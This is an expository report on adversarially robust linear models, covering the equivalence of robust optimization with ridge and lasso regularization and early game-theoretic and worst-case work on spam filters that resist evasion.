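# Adversarially robust linear models and the equivalence of robustness with regularization

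## What does it mean to train a linear model against an adversary?

An adversarially robust linear model is trained to do well under the worst small change to the data, whereas an ordinary model is trained only to do well on the data as they stand. Regularization adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss to stop the model from fitting noise. For several of the most common linear models, including ridge regression and support vector machines, adversarial training and regularization are the same optimization problem. Fitting one of these models therefore also protects it against a particular adversary, even if that was not the intent.

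### Linear predictors, losses and overfitting

A linear model takes d numbers that describe a case, called its features x. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds an intercept b, which gives w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. In regression this number is the prediction, such as a patient's blood sugar a year from now. In classification the labels are +1 and −1 (spam and not spam, for instance), and the sign of w·x + b gives the predicted label.

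Training uses n examples with known answers to choose w and b so that a loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, is small. Least squares uses the squared loss r_i², where the residual r_i = y_i − w·x_i is the true answer minus the prediction. (In regression, one can subtract the averages from the data and leave b out.) Classifiers need a loss that depends on the score y(w·x + b), which is positive when the predicted sign is right. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), is zero for scores of 1 or more and increases linearly as the score falls below 1. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), is similar but smooth, and it never reaches zero. A score of 0.4 gives a hinge loss of 0.6 and a logistic loss of about 0.51, while a score of 3 gives losses of 0 and about 0.05.

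A small training loss is no guarantee of good predictions on new cases. Suppose two features differ by at most 0.01 in every training example, and least squares settles on the weights 100 and −99 because this combination happens to reproduce some noise in the answers. If the second feature of a new case is off by 0.1, the prediction moves by 9.9. This is overfitting, and the usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the weights. Ridge regression minimizes

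(1/n) Σ r_i² + λ‖w‖_2²

and lasso minimizes

(1/n) Σ r_i² + λ‖w‖_1

where the first penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights and the second is λ times the sum of their absolute values. Lasso tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so people use it when they expect only a few features to matter. The textbook account of why penalties work is that they limit the complexity of the model, and so limit the gap between training error and test error. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proposed a different account: think of the test data as a disturbed copy of the training data, and the penalty as insurance against the disturbance.

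### The min-max problem

To make that idea exact, one writes training as a game with two moves. The learner picks the weights. Then an adversary, who knows the weights, changes the data in whatever way makes the loss largest, within a fixed collection of allowed changes called the perturbation set or uncertainty set. The learner therefore wants the weights whose worst case is least bad:

min over w, b of [ max over (δ_1, …, δ_n) in U of Σ loss(y_i, w·(x_i + δ_i) + b) ]

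Here δ_i is the change to example i and U is the perturbation set. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, treat the regression version, in which the changes form a matrix Δ added to the data matrix X (one row per example, one column per feature). They describe U as the user's belief about the errors in X. The changes may come from a real opponent, such as a spammer, or from a badly calibrated instrument, in which case the adversary is only a way of describing the worst case.

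The min-max form comes from robust optimization, a branch of operations research that took shape in the late 1990s. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, a survey by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), explains that robust optimization describes uncertainty by a set of possible values, whereas stochastic optimization uses a probability distribution. Part of the motive is computational. In the survey's opening example, solving 600 robust portfolio problems on a laptop took a bit under ten minutes, while solving eight exact stochastic versions took about 5.2 hours. The exact solutions were slightly better on the return data used to compute them, but once random errors of up to 2% entered the returns, one of the robust approaches always beat them.

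Adding an inner maximum can also make an easy problem hard. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that the robust version of an arbitrary convex problem is in general intractable. (A convex problem has a bowl-shaped objective, so any local minimum is a global one.) For linear models, the outer problem stays convex. The squared, hinge and logistic losses are convex in the weights when the adversary's changes are held fixed, and the maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) relies on this convexity in its analysis of logistic regression. The remaining difficulty is computing the inner maximum.

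Machine learning researchers usually call this problem adversarial training. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) describes it as a robust optimization problem in which the loss on attacked inputs replaces the ordinary training loss.

### A different sense of "robust"

Statisticians had long used the word "robust" in a different sense. *The Trimmed Lasso* (Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder, 2017) quotes Peter Huber, a founder of robust statistics, who called the word "loaded with many—sometimes inconsistent—connotations". Robust statistics guards mainly against outliers, a few records that may be grossly wrong, such as one with a misplaced decimal point. One of its standard tools, least trimmed squares, drops a set number of the records with the largest residuals and fits the rest. If five residuals are 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 40, and the method may drop one record, it drops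 the one with residual 40.

Bertsimas and colleagues call this a "min-min" problem, because the person fitting the model chooses both the weights and the points to discard so as to make the loss smaller. This is an optimistic view of errors, while robust optimization takes a pessimistic one. Its adversary makes the loss larger, usually by changing many records a little, and the record with a residual of 40 stays in the fit.

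The remedies also differ. Robust statistics mostly changes the loss, for instance from squared to absolute residuals, so that large errors count for less. Bertsimas and Copenhaver observe that robust optimization generally keeps the loss and adds a penalty. Xu and colleagues add that much of robust statistics measures how sensitive a given method is, whereas robust optimization builds a less sensitive method from an existing one. A model can be robust in one sense but not the other, and everything below concerns the min-max sense.

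### Norms, dual norms and the worst change

We limit the adversary by bounding the norm ‖δ‖ of its perturbation δ. A norm measures the size of a vector. It is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. This report mostly uses three norms. The l2 norm is ordinary length. The l1 norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, like the distance walked along city blocks. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. With two features, the vectors of l2 norm at most 1 fill a disc, those of l1 norm at most 1 fill a diamond with its corners on the axes, and those of l-infinity norm at most 1 fill a square with sides parallel to the axes.

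An adversary with an l-infinity limit of ε can change every feature by up to ε at the same time. With an l1 limit of ε, the sizes of its changes to all the features can total at most ε.

Changing x to x + δ changes the prediction by w·δ, so the adversary's power over one example comes down to how large w·δ can get. The dual norm is the name for that maximum when δ has size at most 1:

‖w‖_* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

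In the two-feature picture, all the changes with the same value of w·δ lie on a line perpendicular to w. As this line moves in the direction of w, the last point it touches on the disc, diamond or square is the worst change. On the disc, that point lies in the direction of w. On the square, it is a corner, unless one weight is zero, in which case all the points on one side are equally bad. On the diamond, it is the corner on the axis of the weight that is larger in absolute value.

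If the limit is ε instead of 1, any allowed δ equals ε times some vector u of size at most 1. Then w·δ = ε(w·u), which is largest when w·u is, and so

max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε = ε‖w‖_*

The subject depends on this line, which can be checked for particular norms. Under an l-infinity limit, w·δ is a sum of d terms w_jδ_j, and the adversary can choose each δ_j separately. It does best by setting δ_j to ε with the sign of w_j, so each term is ε|w_j| and the sum is ε times the l1 norm of w. Under an l2 limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that w·δ is at most the product of the lengths of w and δ, with equality when δ points along w. So l1 is dual to l-infinity and l2 is dual to itself. More generally, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver recall, the l_p norm is dual to the l_q norm when 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the dual of the dual is the original norm.

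Take w = (3, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1. The l1 norm of w is 6, its l2 norm is √14, about 3.742, and its l-infinity norm is 3.

| Limit of 0.1 on δ in | Worst δ | Largest w·δ |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity norm | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |
| l2 norm | about (0.080, −0.027, 0.053) | 0.1 × 3.742 ≈ 0.374 |
| l1 norm | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |

An adversary's strength depends on the norm as well as on ε. The l-infinity change in the first row has an l2 length of about 0.173, which exceeds the limit in the second row. The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. A model with 10,000 weights of 0.01 each has l2 norm 1 and l1 norm 100, so at ε = 0.1 an l2 adversary can shift its prediction by 0.1, while an l-infinity adversary can shift it by 10.

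If δ is allowed, so is −δ, so the adversary can shift the prediction for this example by any amount between −ε‖w‖_* and +ε‖w‖_*. This reduces the adversary's search from d coordinates to a single interval. For a convex loss, the worst point is at one of the interval's two ends. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* to obtain a closed form for adversarial training.

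### One budget for all examples, or one for each

So far the adversary has attacked a single example. With n examples, we can limit the adversary in two ways. Under a per-example budget, it can move each example independently by up to ε. Under a shared budget, the movements of all the examples can total at most c.

Two examples with one feature show the difference between a shared budget and a separate budget for each example. Both examples have label +1, at x = 0.2 and x = 0.45, and the model has w = 2 and b = 0. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.9, so their hinge losses are 0.6 and 0.1, for a total of 0.7. Moving either example to the left raises its loss by twice the distance moved. An adversary with a shared budget of 0.2 raises the total by 0.4, to 1.1, however it divides the budget between the examples. An adversary with a budget of 0.2 for each example moves both and raises the total by 0.8,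 to 1.5.

Now put the second example at x = 1.5, where its score is 3 and its loss zero. The shared-budget adversary spends everything on the first example and again adds 0.4. The per-example adversary also adds only 0.4 this time, because a score of 3 falls to 2.6 when the second example moves by 0.2, and the hinge loss there is still zero. What the shared budget adds, 0.4, is c times the dual norm of w in both cases, whichever examples are near the boundary. It stands outside the loss, as a penalty does:

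Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)) + c‖w‖_*

With a per-example budget the extra term sits inside each example's loss, where the max can swallow it:

Σ max(0, 1 + ε‖w‖_* − y_i(w·x_i + b))

The first formula applies only when at least one example already has a nonzero loss. If both examples were at 1.5, an adversary with a budget of 0.2 could not increase the loss, so the formula would overstate the adversary's effect.

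If two examples share a budget of c, their possible movements form a diamond when plotted with one example's movement on each axis. Giving each example its own budget produces a square instead. At the corners of the smallest square around the diamond, both examples move by the full c, for a total of 2c. With n examples the total is nc. Xu and colleagues use this comparison to criticize earlier work on robust classification, all of which gave each example its own budget. They consider that overly conservative because it guards against a worst-case disturbance of every example at once. The objection is a good one for noise, since independent errors are rarely all at their worst together. It is weaker when an attacker can alter every input, and standard adversarial training keeps the per-example budget.

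Budgets can also apply to the columns of the data matrix, limiting each feature's total error across all examples. Ribeiro and colleagues compare row and column budgets for regression. Limits on the rows give adversarial training, while limits on the columns give the square-root lasso, which is lasso with the square root of the mean squared error as its loss.

### Two senses of "equivalence"

A robust problem can be called "equivalent" to a regularized one in two senses. In the strong sense, for every weight vector, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty, so the two problems have the same minimizers. The identity for the shared budget above holds in this sense whenever some example has a nonzero loss. In the weak sense, the objectives differ, but every solution of one problem also solves the other once the parameter is retuned.

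A single data point with x = 1 and y = 2 illustrates the weak sense of equivalence. With the penalty λw², the best weight is 2/(1 + λ). With the penalty μ|w|, it is 2 − μ/2, as long as μ is at most 4. The choices λ = 1 and μ = 2 both give a weight of 1, and λ = 3 and μ = 3 both give 0.5. Every ridge solution here therefore also solves the problem with penalty μ|w| for some μ. The same reasoning lets Xu and colleagues replace a penalty on the norm of w with the squared norm used in the standard support vector machine.

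Papers often don't state this distinction. Bertsimas and colleagues write that least squares with each column's perturbation limited to size μ "is equivalent to" lasso with penalty μ‖w‖_1, but the worst-case loss is then half the square of (‖r‖_2 + μ‖w‖_1), where r is the vector of residuals. That matches lasso only after the penalty is re-tuned. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, is more careful and calls the two problems "essentially equivalent". Under the strong sense of equivalence, the penalty equals the adversary's budget, so a user who knows how noisy the measurements are can set the penalty directly. After re-tuning, the relationship between the two depends on the data, and often nobody can write it down.

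Some robust problems are not equivalent to the corresponding penalized ones in either sense. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that when the strong identity fails, the solutions of the robust problem over all budgets and those of the penalized problem over all penalty strengths may have no point in common. The identity does hold exactly in some cases, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, found one that yields lasso. For which losses and perturbation sets does the inner maximum reduce to a penalty?

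## How did early work model a spammer or other opponent of a classifier?

Most classifiers built to withstand active opponents between 2004 and 2012 were spam filters, and their adversaries did not have norm budgets. A spammer adds innocent words, avoids incriminating ones, or sends test messages to find out what the filter blocks. Some models of this behaviour lead to convex training problems, but none reduces to a penalty that depends only on the weights.

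### A spammer who pays for every change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter. Naive Bayes treats words as independent clues. For each word, it takes the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and it adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The sum, plus a constant, gives the log odds that the message is spam, so naive Bayes is a linear classifier. The filter blocks a message whose log odds exceed a threshold, and the threshold is higher when blocking legitimate mail is more costly.

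The spammer can alter only spam, incurs a cost for each change, and earns a fixed amount when a message gets through. In the main experiment, a delivered message is worth 20 and each added word costs 1. The spammer's best response is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, provided it costs less than the message is worth. If a message scores 3 above the threshold and the best available words lower the score by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, the spammer adds all three. When changes differ in cost, finding the best set is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Dalvi and colleagues round the scores and then use dynamic programming.

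To respond, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer would turn into the message x′ that it has just received:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x that the spammer would send as x′

The filter counts messages that the spammer would not change as they are, and it keeps the original probabilities for legitimate mail. It then chooses the label with the higher expected utility. It calculates this choice directly, without solving a convex problem in the weights, and the resulting rule is generally no longer linear.

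Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table gives the errors when blocking a legitimate message counts ten times as much as missing a spam message.

| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes: spam missed / legitimate mail blocked | Adversary-aware filter: spam missed / legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 / 2 | not applicable |
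| Adds up to 20 words | 481 / 2 | 93 / 0 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 / 2 | 164 / 1 |

Naive Bayes missed every spam message once the spammer could add words, while the adversary-aware filter did as well as naive Bayes had done without an opponent. However, that filter was given the spammer's cost function and tested against exactly the attack it assumed. It also gives a message x a spam probability of zero if the assumed spammer would have disguised x, unless x is itself a disguise for some other message. A spammer who sends x unedited therefore gets through. A min-max classifier avoids this problem because its adversary can always leave a message unchanged.

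Ideally, one would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. According to Dalvi and colleagues, an equilibrium always exists if each change to a message either lowers the spammer's utility by one unit or is impossible, and it can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But with only 10 words to include or leave out, there are 1,024 possible messages and 2^1024 possible filters, so they concentrate on a single move by each player. When they simulated repeated rounds, the game never settled, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate email.

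### Finding a cheap evasion by querying the filter

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call it unrealistic to assume that spammers have perfect knowledge of a filter, since real spammers can't see its weights. They study how much an attacker can learn by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one blocked message, one accepted message, and an ideal message that makes the best sales pitch. The cost of any other message is the sum of its differences from the ideal one, each multiplied by the cost of changing that feature. The attacker tries to find an accepted message with close to the minimum cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

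If the features are continuous, an attacker can quickly learn a linear classifier's relative weights. The attacker changes the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. A binary search along that feature finds a point very close to the decision boundary, and similar searches along the other features give their weights relative to that feature's weight. The attacker then changes only the feature with the largest ratio of absolute weight to cost. With weights (3, −1, 2), unit costs and a score 6 above the threshold, the lowest-cost evasion lowers the first feature by 2, while using only the third feature would cost 3. An l1 limit produces the same concentrated attack. With unit costs, the attack's cost is the score's distance from the threshold divided by the largest absolute weight.

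The attacker's problem is harder when each word is either present or absent, because each word can change only once and changing a single word with a large weight may not be enough. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete. But an attacker who counts every changed word equally does not need to know all the weights. The attacker lists the differences between an accepted message and the ideal spam, undoes every difference that isn't needed for acceptance, and replaces pairs of differences with a single new one where possible. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

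In simulations, the attack came closer to the minimum than this guarantee requires. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, also a linear classifier, on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features, and set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the attacker needed a median of 34 word changes and about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 12 changes and about 10,000 queries against maximum entropy. No successful attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the attacker found no word that changed the label.

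Tens of thousands of test messages is a lot, but Lowd and Meek expect that knowledge of spam would reduce the number considerably. They attribute the difference between the filters to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights, which gave a few well-chosen words more effect. Their paper describes only the attack and does not cover how to train a better filter.

### Deleting the most useful features

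Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train a classifier to avoid relying on a few large weights. Their adversary sets K features of each example to zero and can choose different features for each one. This covers a spammer who drops telltale words and a camera with dead pixels. Earlier work on robust classifiers had instead allowed each example to lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around its recorded position.

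Leaving out the intercept, the score of an example is the sum of the terms a_j = y w_j x_j. Deleting feature j removes a_j from the sum, so the most harmful choice is to delete the K largest terms. The worst-case hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y w·x + s), where s is the sum of the K largest terms y w_j x_j

For x = (1, 1, 1), y = 1 and K = 1, the weights (3, 1, 1) give a score of 5, which falls to 2 when the adversary deletes the first feature. The weights (5/3, 5/3, 5/3) also give a score of 5, but deleting any one feature lowers it only to 10/3. An adversary who can instead move every feature by up to ε lowers both scores by 5ε, because both weight vectors have an l1 norm of 5.

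No norm of the weights can match the damage from deletion exactly, because a norm gives each weight vector one fixed value, while which of the two models loses more depends on the example. At x = (1, 1, 1), deleting one feature can lower the score by 3 with weights (3, 1, 1) and by 5/3 with the equal weights. At x = (0.1, 1, 1), the weights (3, 1, 1) give terms of 0.3, 1 and 1, so one deletion lowers the score by at most 1, while the equal weights can still lose 5/3. A norm can still give an upper bound. If all features lie between −1 and 1, deleting K of them changes x by at most K in l1 norm, which lowers the score by at most K times the largest absolute weight. For weights (3, 1, 1) and K = 1, this bound is exact at (1, 1, 1) but three times the true damage at (0.1, 1, 1).

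The training problem is convex, because s is the largest of several sums, each linear in w. Written directly, though, it still contains an inner maximum for every example. Globerson and Roweis remove it with linear-programming duality, which turns a maximum into a minimum with the same value. First, they let the adversary delete fractions of features, α_j between 0 and 1 with a total of K. This does not change the maximum, since a linear function over this set reaches its maximum at a point where every α_j is 0 or 1. The dual problem is then

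s = min over z, v of K z + Σ_j v_j, subject to v_j ≥ 0 and z + v_j ≥ a_j

To see why, choose any number z and any K of the terms. Their sum is K z plus the amounts by which they exceed z, some of which may be negative. It is therefore at most K z plus all the positive excesses, and v_j is exactly this positive excess at the optimum. Setting z to the K-th largest term gives equality. For terms 3, 1, 1 and K = 1, z = 3 gives 3 + 0 and z = 1 gives 1 + 2, both equal to s, while z = 0 gives 5. (This version deletes exactly K features. Allowing the adversary to delete fewer adds the constraint z ≥ 0.)

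Since the learner is also minimizing, the two minimizations merge into a single problem:

min over w, z, v, t of ½‖w‖_2² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i w·x_i + t_i)

subject to t_i ≥ K z_i + Σ_j v_ij, v_ij ≥ 0 and z_i + v_ij ≥ y_i w_j x_ij

Here C sets the weight of the loss relative to the penalty. This is a quadratic program, as for a support vector machine, but with on the order of n × d variables instead of n + d. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand examples and a thousand features. It keeps the squared l2 penalty. As Xu and colleagues point out, this and other early work on robust classifiers made an already regularized model robust, so this work did not explain where the penalty came from.

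Globerson and Roweis also consider a weaker adversary, who must delete the same K features from every example. The training problem is still convex in w, but the worst case is harder to compute because the adversary maximizes a sum of hinge losses over one shared choice of features. They found no efficient alternative to trying every set of K features, so training can be impractical.

Their experiments used small training sets, often 50 examples per class. To test the classifiers on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. The support vector machine's error rose faster than the robust classifier's. On a public set of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, the robust classifier was better even with no deletions, which they attributed to overfitting by the support vector machine or to changes in the data. On their own spam collection,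 the robust classifier was better until about 20 words were deleted, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

These tests deleted features at random, so they are weak evidence about a spammer who picks the worst words to delete. With 50 pixels missing, the best setting for telling 4 from 7 was K = 25, because random deletion does less harm than a worst-case attack of the same size. If the deletions are random, training on the average case may be better. *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014) trains a classifier for random deletions, and on MNIST it beat the worst-case method whenever more than 10% of the features were missing.

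### Features of unequal value

In a medical diagnosis, losing one blood test may matter much more than losing another. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, give each feature a value v_j and let the adversary delete any set of features whose values total at most N. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) extend the method in a longer paper of the same title. They require the classifier to have a margin on every subset of features the adversary can leave. The required margin grows with the total value of the remaining features, so the classifier must be more confident when it has lost less information.

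Written out in full, this is a linear program with over 4 million constraints per message when there are 57 words of equal value and N = 5. Dekel and colleagues use duality to find a much smaller convex program, in which the number of variables and constraints is proportional to n × d. It is exact when every v_j is 0 or 1. For other values it is a conservative approximation, and they bound its gap from the exact program.

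Dekel and colleagues replace the squared l2 penalty with a cap B on the absolute value of every weight, which limits the l-infinity norm of w. This encourages dense models that spread their weight over many features, whereas Lasso tends to produce sparse models, with many zero weights. Dekel and colleagues point out that sparse models are more vulnerable to missing features, though often attractive for other reasons. Whether a sparse model is robust thus depends on the adversary. A small l1 norm helps when the adversary changes every feature slightly, but many moderate weights are better when it deletes features.

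The cap also helps when features arrive corrupted instead of missing. Suppose the adversary chooses N features and independent random noise with mean zero replaces their values. If all values lie between −1 and 1, the noise adds at most N terms, each of size at most B. These partly cancel, so their sum is typically no larger than about B√N. Dekel and Shamir show that a classifier with a margin somewhat larger than this on the surviving features is almost as safe against corruption as against deletion. The result would not hold if the adversary could also choose the corrupted values, because it could then keep the terms from cancelling.

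One of their experiments compared a support vector machine with their robust classifier when features were missing from the test data. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped 20% of the labels, and added two features that were exact copies of the label. When they removed one copy from the test data, neither method made any errors. When they removed both, the support vector machine's error was 0.477, close to guessing, and the robust classifier's was 0.22, where the best possible rate was about 0.2. However, they had set their method to treat these two features as ten times as valuable as the others.

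Dekel and Shamir had no such inside knowledge of the spam and digit data, where they tested a greedy adversary that deletes the most valuable features of each example. Their linear program and a faster variant based on the Perceptron (an algorithm that updates the weights one example at a time) both did better than the support vector machine. They compared their methods with Globerson and Roweis's only under random deletion, where Dekel and Shamir's linear program also had lower error.

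### When the opponent has goals of its own

A deleting adversary tries to maximize the classifier's loss, whereas a spammer wants to sell something and gains nothing from a message edited until it no longer sells. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) and *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) model the learner and the sender as players who move simultaneously and have separate cost functions, which need not be opposed. Both papers identify conditions under which there is exactly one Nash equilibrium and derive algorithms to find it. The 2012 paper applies the approach to logistic regression and the support vector machine, with email spam as the test case.

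A standard result of game theory guarantees an equilibrium if the costs are continuous, each player's possible moves form a closed, bounded and convex set, and each player's cost is convex in that player's own move. These conditions do not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique, as a small example shows. Suppose spam contains a telltale word at a rate of 1, and the sender cuts the rate to 1 − a. The filter gives the word a weight w, so the spam's score is w(1 − a). The filter's target for this score is 1, and it minimizes (1 − w(1 − a))² + λw². The sender wants a low score but loses sales by editing, and minimizes w(1 − a) + 2.5a². Each cost is convex in the player's own move, and the sender's best response is a = w/5.

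With λ = 1, the only equilibrium has w ≈ 0.50, and the sender removes about 10% of the word's uses. With λ = 0.01 there are three equilibria, at w ≈ 1.34, w = 4 and w ≈ 4.66, where the sender removes 27%, 80% and 93%. In the last two, the filter relies heavily on the word, so the sender removes most of its uses, and the filter then needs a large weight to get anything from those that are left. The filter's objective (lower is better) is about 0.02 in the first equilibrium, 0.2 in the second and 0.68 in the third. Uniqueness matters because a filter that plays its part of one equilibrium has no guarantee if the sender plays another. In this example, a stronger penalty on the weight makes the equilibrium unique.

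The learner can instead move first, which is often more realistic because a provider installs a filter and spammers then react to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. Torkamani (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, credits Brückner and Scheffer with a formulation that approximates its solution. In the example with λ = 0.01, the learner can substitute the sender's reply a = w/5 into its own objective and minimize over w alone. The best weight is about 1.32, so moving first rules out the two worse equilibria. But the objective is no longer convex, and it has a second, worse local minimum near w = 3.38 where a simple search could get stuck.

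A game is zero-sum if one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. Torkamani notes that such a game takes the min-max form, so the leader's problem stays convex for the usual losses. But the model is pessimistic, because it ignores the sales a spammer loses by editing messages and so guards against attacks that no spammer would find worthwhile.

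## Why does least squares with uncertain data become ridge or lasso regression?

Seven years before the first spam game, two groups of researchers independently studied an adversary that does reduce to a penalty. They were concerned with measurement errors, and their adversary is the worst set of errors within a known bound. Bounding the total error in the data matrix leads to a ridge-type penalty. Later work showed that a separate bound on the error in each column leads to a lasso-type penalty.

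### Errors of limited total size

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, considered least squares when the data matrix X and the targets y both contain unknown errors of limited size. They choose the weights that minimize the largest residual error these unknowns could cause. Leave the targets aside for now, and let c limit the Frobenius norm of the change Δ to the matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then, for every w,

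max over ‖Δ‖_F ≤ c of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖_2 = ‖y − Xw‖_2 + c‖w‖_2

The right-hand side is the ordinary residual length plus c times the length of w. El Ghaoui and Lebret interpret their method as Tikhonov regularization, the numerical analyst's name for a ridge-type penalty. The advantage of their method, they write, is that the error bound determines the strength of the penalty. The computation takes about as long as one singular value decomposition of X, a standard matrix factorization. They also treat errors with a known structure, such as that of a Toeplitz matrix, whose entries are equal along each diagonal.

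Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) arrived at the same penalty in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, and learned of El Ghaoui and Lebret's work while preparing the paper. They wanted an alternative to total least squares, which adjusts the data matrix X and the targets until some weights fit them exactly. Total least squares may change X a great deal, even when X is almost exact, if the targets are far from any linear combination of its columns. An explicit bound on the errors prevents this.

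Chandrasekaran and colleagues limit the spectral norm of Δ, the largest factor by which Δ can lengthen a vector. For the same c, this allows many more errors than limiting the Frobenius norm. In 100 dimensions, for example, 0.5 times the identity matrix has a spectral norm of 0.5 but a Frobenius norm of 5. The penalty is still c‖w‖_2, because the worst Δ has rank one (all its columns are multiples of one vector), and the two norms are equal for such matrices.

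If errors in the targets have their own limit c_y, the worst case adds the constant c_y to the loss, and the best weights stay the same. If a single Frobenius-norm limit c covers errors in the matrix and the targets together, the targets behave like an extra column with a weight of fixed size 1. The penalty then becomes c√(‖w‖_2² + 1), which changes the best weights. This penalty has zero gradient at w = 0, so it shrinks the weights but never makes all of them exactly zero unless every feature is orthogonal to the targets.

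### Errors limited column by column

In the lasso result, the error in each column has its own limit. Xu and colleagues allow column j of the matrix to change by any vector of l2 length at most c_j, whatever happens to the other columns. They have in mind features that come out of noisy pre-processing, where the user knows roughly how large the noise in each feature is. The worst-case loss is then

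‖y − Xw‖_2 + Σ_j c_j|w_j|

A feature measured without error has c_j = 0, so its weight is not penalized. If all the limits equal c, the sum is c‖w‖_1, and dividing the expression by √n gives the square-root lasso with λ = c/√n. Equal limits make sense only if the columns are on a common scale, so Xu and colleagues normalize the columns first.

Xu and colleagues also suggest choosing c_j so that the error in a column exceeds it only with some small probability. If the user knows only the mean and variance of the errors, a convex program bounds this probability, and a bisection search finds a suitable c_j. As a rough example, suppose the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a column of 400 examples, the error has a length of about 0.1 × √400 = 2, so λ is about 2/√400 = 0.1. With 40,000 examples, the length is about 20 and λ is still about 0.1. A user who sets c_j to match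 the expected size of the error therefore keeps the same penalty strength as the data grows.

In both the Frobenius and the column-wise problem, all examples draw on the same budget, so the penalty stands outside the loss.

### One proof for both penalties

Fix the weights w and let r = y − Xw. After the adversary's change, the residual vector is r − Δw. By the triangle inequality,

‖r − Δw‖_2 ≤ ‖r‖_2 + ‖Δw‖_2

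so it remains to limit the length of Δw. Under a Frobenius budget, entry i of Δw is the dot product of row i of Δ with w, which is at most the length of the row times ‖w‖_2. Squaring and adding over the rows gives ‖Δw‖_2 ≤ c‖w‖_2. Under column budgets, Δw is a sum of columns, each multiplied by its weight, so its length is at most Σ c|w_j| = c‖w‖_1.

To show that the adversary can reach these limits, let u be the residual scaled to length 1, u = r/‖r‖_2, and choose the change

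Δ_ij = −c u_i v_j

where v is w/‖w‖_2 under the Frobenius budget and the list of signs of the weights under column budgets. This Δ has rank one and stays within its budget. Its effect on the residual is

r − Δw = r + c(v·w)u

Here v·w equals ‖w‖_2 in the Frobenius case and ‖w‖_1 in the column case. Because u points in the same direction as r, the lengths add exactly and the upper bound holds with equality. (If r is zero, any u of length 1 will do.)

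The worked example has two training points with residuals 3 and 4, so ‖r‖_2 = 5 and u = (0.6, 0.8). It uses w = (1, −2) and c = 0.5. In the last row of the table, the sum of the column lengths is at most 0.5.

| Limit of 0.5 on | Worst change to the example with residual 3 | Worst change to the example with residual 4 | New residuals | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | (−0.13, 0.27) | (−0.18, 0.36) | 3.67, 4.89 | 5 + 0.5 × √5 ≈ 6.12 |
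| Length of each column | (−0.3, 0.3) | (−0.4, 0.4) | 3.9, 5.2 | 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 |
| Sum of column lengths | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.4) | 3.6, 4.8 | 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 |

In every row, the adversary moves the example with the larger residual further, in the ratio 4 to 3. It changes the features in the same patterns as an attack on a single example under an l2 limit (first row), an l-infinity limit (second row) and an l1 limit (third row).

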